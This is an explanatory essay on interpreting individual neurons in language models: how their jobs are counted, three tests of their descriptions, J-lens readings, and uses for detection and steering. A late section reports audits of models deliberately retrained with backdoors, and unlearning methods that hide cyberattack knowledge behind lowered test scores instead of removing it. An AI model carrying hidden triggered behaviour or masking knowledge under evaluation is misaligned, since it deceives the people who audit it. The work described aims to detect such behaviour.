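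Counting each pole separately makes neurons look more specialized than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron had positive activations for ships and negative ones for French verbs, each pole would respond to one thing, although the neuron responded to two. This seems a reasonable way to count, because later layers can use the sign to distinguish the two. But it means we can't compare the 90% directly with older figures for whole neurons.

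The estimate depends even more on what counts as one job. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. If the weak activations are included, each neuron could be said to cover one broad topic or several narrow ones. When Cammarata looked closely at smaller samples of strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks a single score matters less than why things share a neuron.

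Cammarata also found that a poor tool can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to some unrelated text, but in those cases it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation.

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's jobs more systematically, relying less on whether a person thinks two texts are related. They trace which earlier neurons caused each of the neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used it, then group activations with similar connections into *modes*. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

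This is better evidence than a list of top examples because it takes into account what the rest of the model does with a neuron. Researchers still have to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Three tests of a description

A description of a neuron is useful if it predicts something its writer hasn't seen. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

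| Test | What the description has to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Let a judge model predict whether the neuron activates in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Supply activations, token by token, that can replace the real ones | Removing the neuron | 73% of the repairable damage undone |
| Writing new inputs | Guide the writing of text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger activations than any in that text |

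The detection test is the easiest because random text rarely relates to the neuron's topic. A judge who knew only that the Titanic neuron had something to do with ships could probably do well. A harder version would use passages about other ships to check whether the description is as precise as it sounds.

Accuracy against random text can also overstate how well the description would work in practice. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage out of 100, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it activates and 5% of the rest. In 100 passages, the judge will usually find the right one but also wrongly pick about five others, so most of its positive predictions will be false.

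In the simulation test, a model reads the description and estimates the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers put these estimates into the network and measure how much of the harm from removing the neuron they undo:

score = (loss without neuron − loss with estimates) / (loss without neuron − best achievable loss)

For example, suppose removing a neuron raises the loss on some text from 2.000 to 2.010, and the best possible estimates could bring it back down to 2.002. An average description would achieve 73% of that 0.008 reduction, or about 0.006, bringing the loss down to about 2.004. A score near 0 means the description is no more useful than deleting the neuron.

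This is a much stronger test than detection because it measures errors by their effect on the model's predictions. But it covers only a neuron's strong activations and replaces only one neuron. Errors could build up if all the neurons were replaced with estimates at once, as they did when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer with transcoders.

Writing new inputs to test a description resembles the experiment in which researchers drew curves for InceptionV1. Because the new text comes from outside the collection that produced the description, it partly answers the worry that the description fits only that collection. But strong activations on text about Colorado wouldn't show that nothing else activates the neuron. For instance, they wouldn't have revealed the rare tornado mode.

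testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader version of this objection. Researchers hope that interpretability will explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, so an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail where they most need it. The post suggests several other kinds of text to try:

- puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt itself
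- random words strung together
- "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- malicious requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards

The BERT illusion is a good reason to take this concern seriously, since the descriptions of BERT's neurons also looked right until researchers tried different text. Current descriptions have passed harder tests than a list of top examples, and 10 billion tokens cover far more of the language than the collections used for BERT. But we can't tell from either fact how a neuron behaves on a glitch token.

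The post also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. A description of the Titanic neuron fails this standard on a passage about the Titanic, because the topic is already obvious. The description would be more useful if the neuron activated when the text didn't mention ships, just as the river features activated without a mention of rivers in the model that completed "the North" with "Fork".

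### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, describe neurons mainly by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the output toward "John". The existing automated description of this neuron, by Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention the name.

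The effect of a neuron in layer 28 is hard to read from its output vector alone, because later layers can change what it means. Shone and Dunlap therefore use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at one layer on the stream at the end of the model. Averaging it over many positions in text produces one matrix J for each layer, and the reading for a neuron is then

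token scores = U · J · w

where w is the neuron's output vector and U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token.

The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of −w. If "John" has a score of −0.4 in the reading for w, an activation of −3 adds (−3) × (−0.4) = 1.2 to the score for "John".

Using this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be true even if many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. The rarity of such cases also makes weights easier to read. Olah and colleagues counted 25 connections between two neurons with five meanings each, but there would be only five if the earlier neuron always added the same concept.

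The word "John" is a convenient example because it names both the software and the evangelist. This neuron alone doesn't give later neurons enough information to distinguish the two, so the ambiguity remains. Whether a shared word counts as a shared concept is also a question in Ait Hou and Hwa's work on words with several meanings.

Some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the J-lens's average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Averaging also hides effects that depend on context, and a reading in terms of tokens can miss a neuron that mainly controls which positions a later attention head attends to.

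Shone and Dunlap also tested whether concepts change from layer to layer by adding a neuron's output at a different layer. They found that the output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes sense because the layers read from and add to the same residual stream. This consistency would also let researchers compare neurons in different layers without first translating between them.

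Facts seem to be spread across neurons, as earlier researchers had found. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact could still be readable. The Dallas example fits this, since "Austin" was still the most likely answer after researchers removed the "Dallas Texas" neurons.

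"Related to the fact" is a loose standard, though, because neurons for Texas, cities and capitals would be related to many facts. To explain how the model recalls one of those facts, researchers also need to know how much each neuron contributes and why the total favours "Austin" over "Houston".

### Detecting and steering with neurons

If these readings are right, they should be useful for practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens readings, without any training or labelled examples.

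The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had also found that sparse autoencoder features detected harmful requests less well than an ordinary trained probe. Neurons may therefore be most useful when there are no labelled examples yet.

Neurons did better at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. An MLP neuron already adds a vector w whenever it activates, and researchers can add w or −w themselves whenever they choose. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as trained steering vectors. The result is good evidence that their readings capture what a neuron's output does. It doesn't show that neurons are better units than directions, since trained directions worked about equally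 well, but using neurons avoids the extra training.

A third use is to find out what further training has done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The models had been deliberately retrained to have hidden behaviours, such as a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. The changed neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. The retraining had largely reused functions the neurons already had.

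They also studied "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped them see how. In some models, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. Someone who saw only the models' lower test scores might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

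This is closer to what testingthewaters asked for, because hidden behaviours are not obvious from ordinary text. But the models were still test cases, and the researchers in the audits knew there was something to find.

### From single neurons to complex behaviour

None of this work explains how a language model writes a program, follows a long argument or comes to refuse a request. Much of the scepticism about Cammarata's essay stems from this gap. He has accepted part of this criticism, saying that the good news is neither unlimited nor a full solution, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

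The best explanations built from neurons so far are for narrow choices. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 to 200 neurons to account for a model's preference between "have" and "has". The largest dense Granite model, which is about the same size as the model they studied, needs 170,000 neurons per token to preserve its predictions as a whole. These counts aren't directly comparable because the larger set has to support the whole prediction of the next word, not only a choice between two verb forms.

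Descriptions of neurons also leave out the attention layers. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, researchers would still need to explain why an attention head carried information from one word in a contract to another three pages later.

Cammarata answers that readable neurons make ordinary experiments possible, and that AI agents can run those experiments on a scale that people can't. Agents could read 286,000 descriptions for one token, and the three tests of descriptions already rely on language models. But even many accurate descriptions can leave the computation unexplained, as the identical neurons for XOR, OR and AND show. An agent would also have to work out how the neurons' contributions combine and predict what the model does when those contributions change.

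The group inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate soon by labeling neurons independently. Its study could confirm that most poles have one main job. To find out whether those jobs together explain complex behavior, researchers could use the descriptions and connections to predict a model's answer to an unfamiliar kind of question before running the model.
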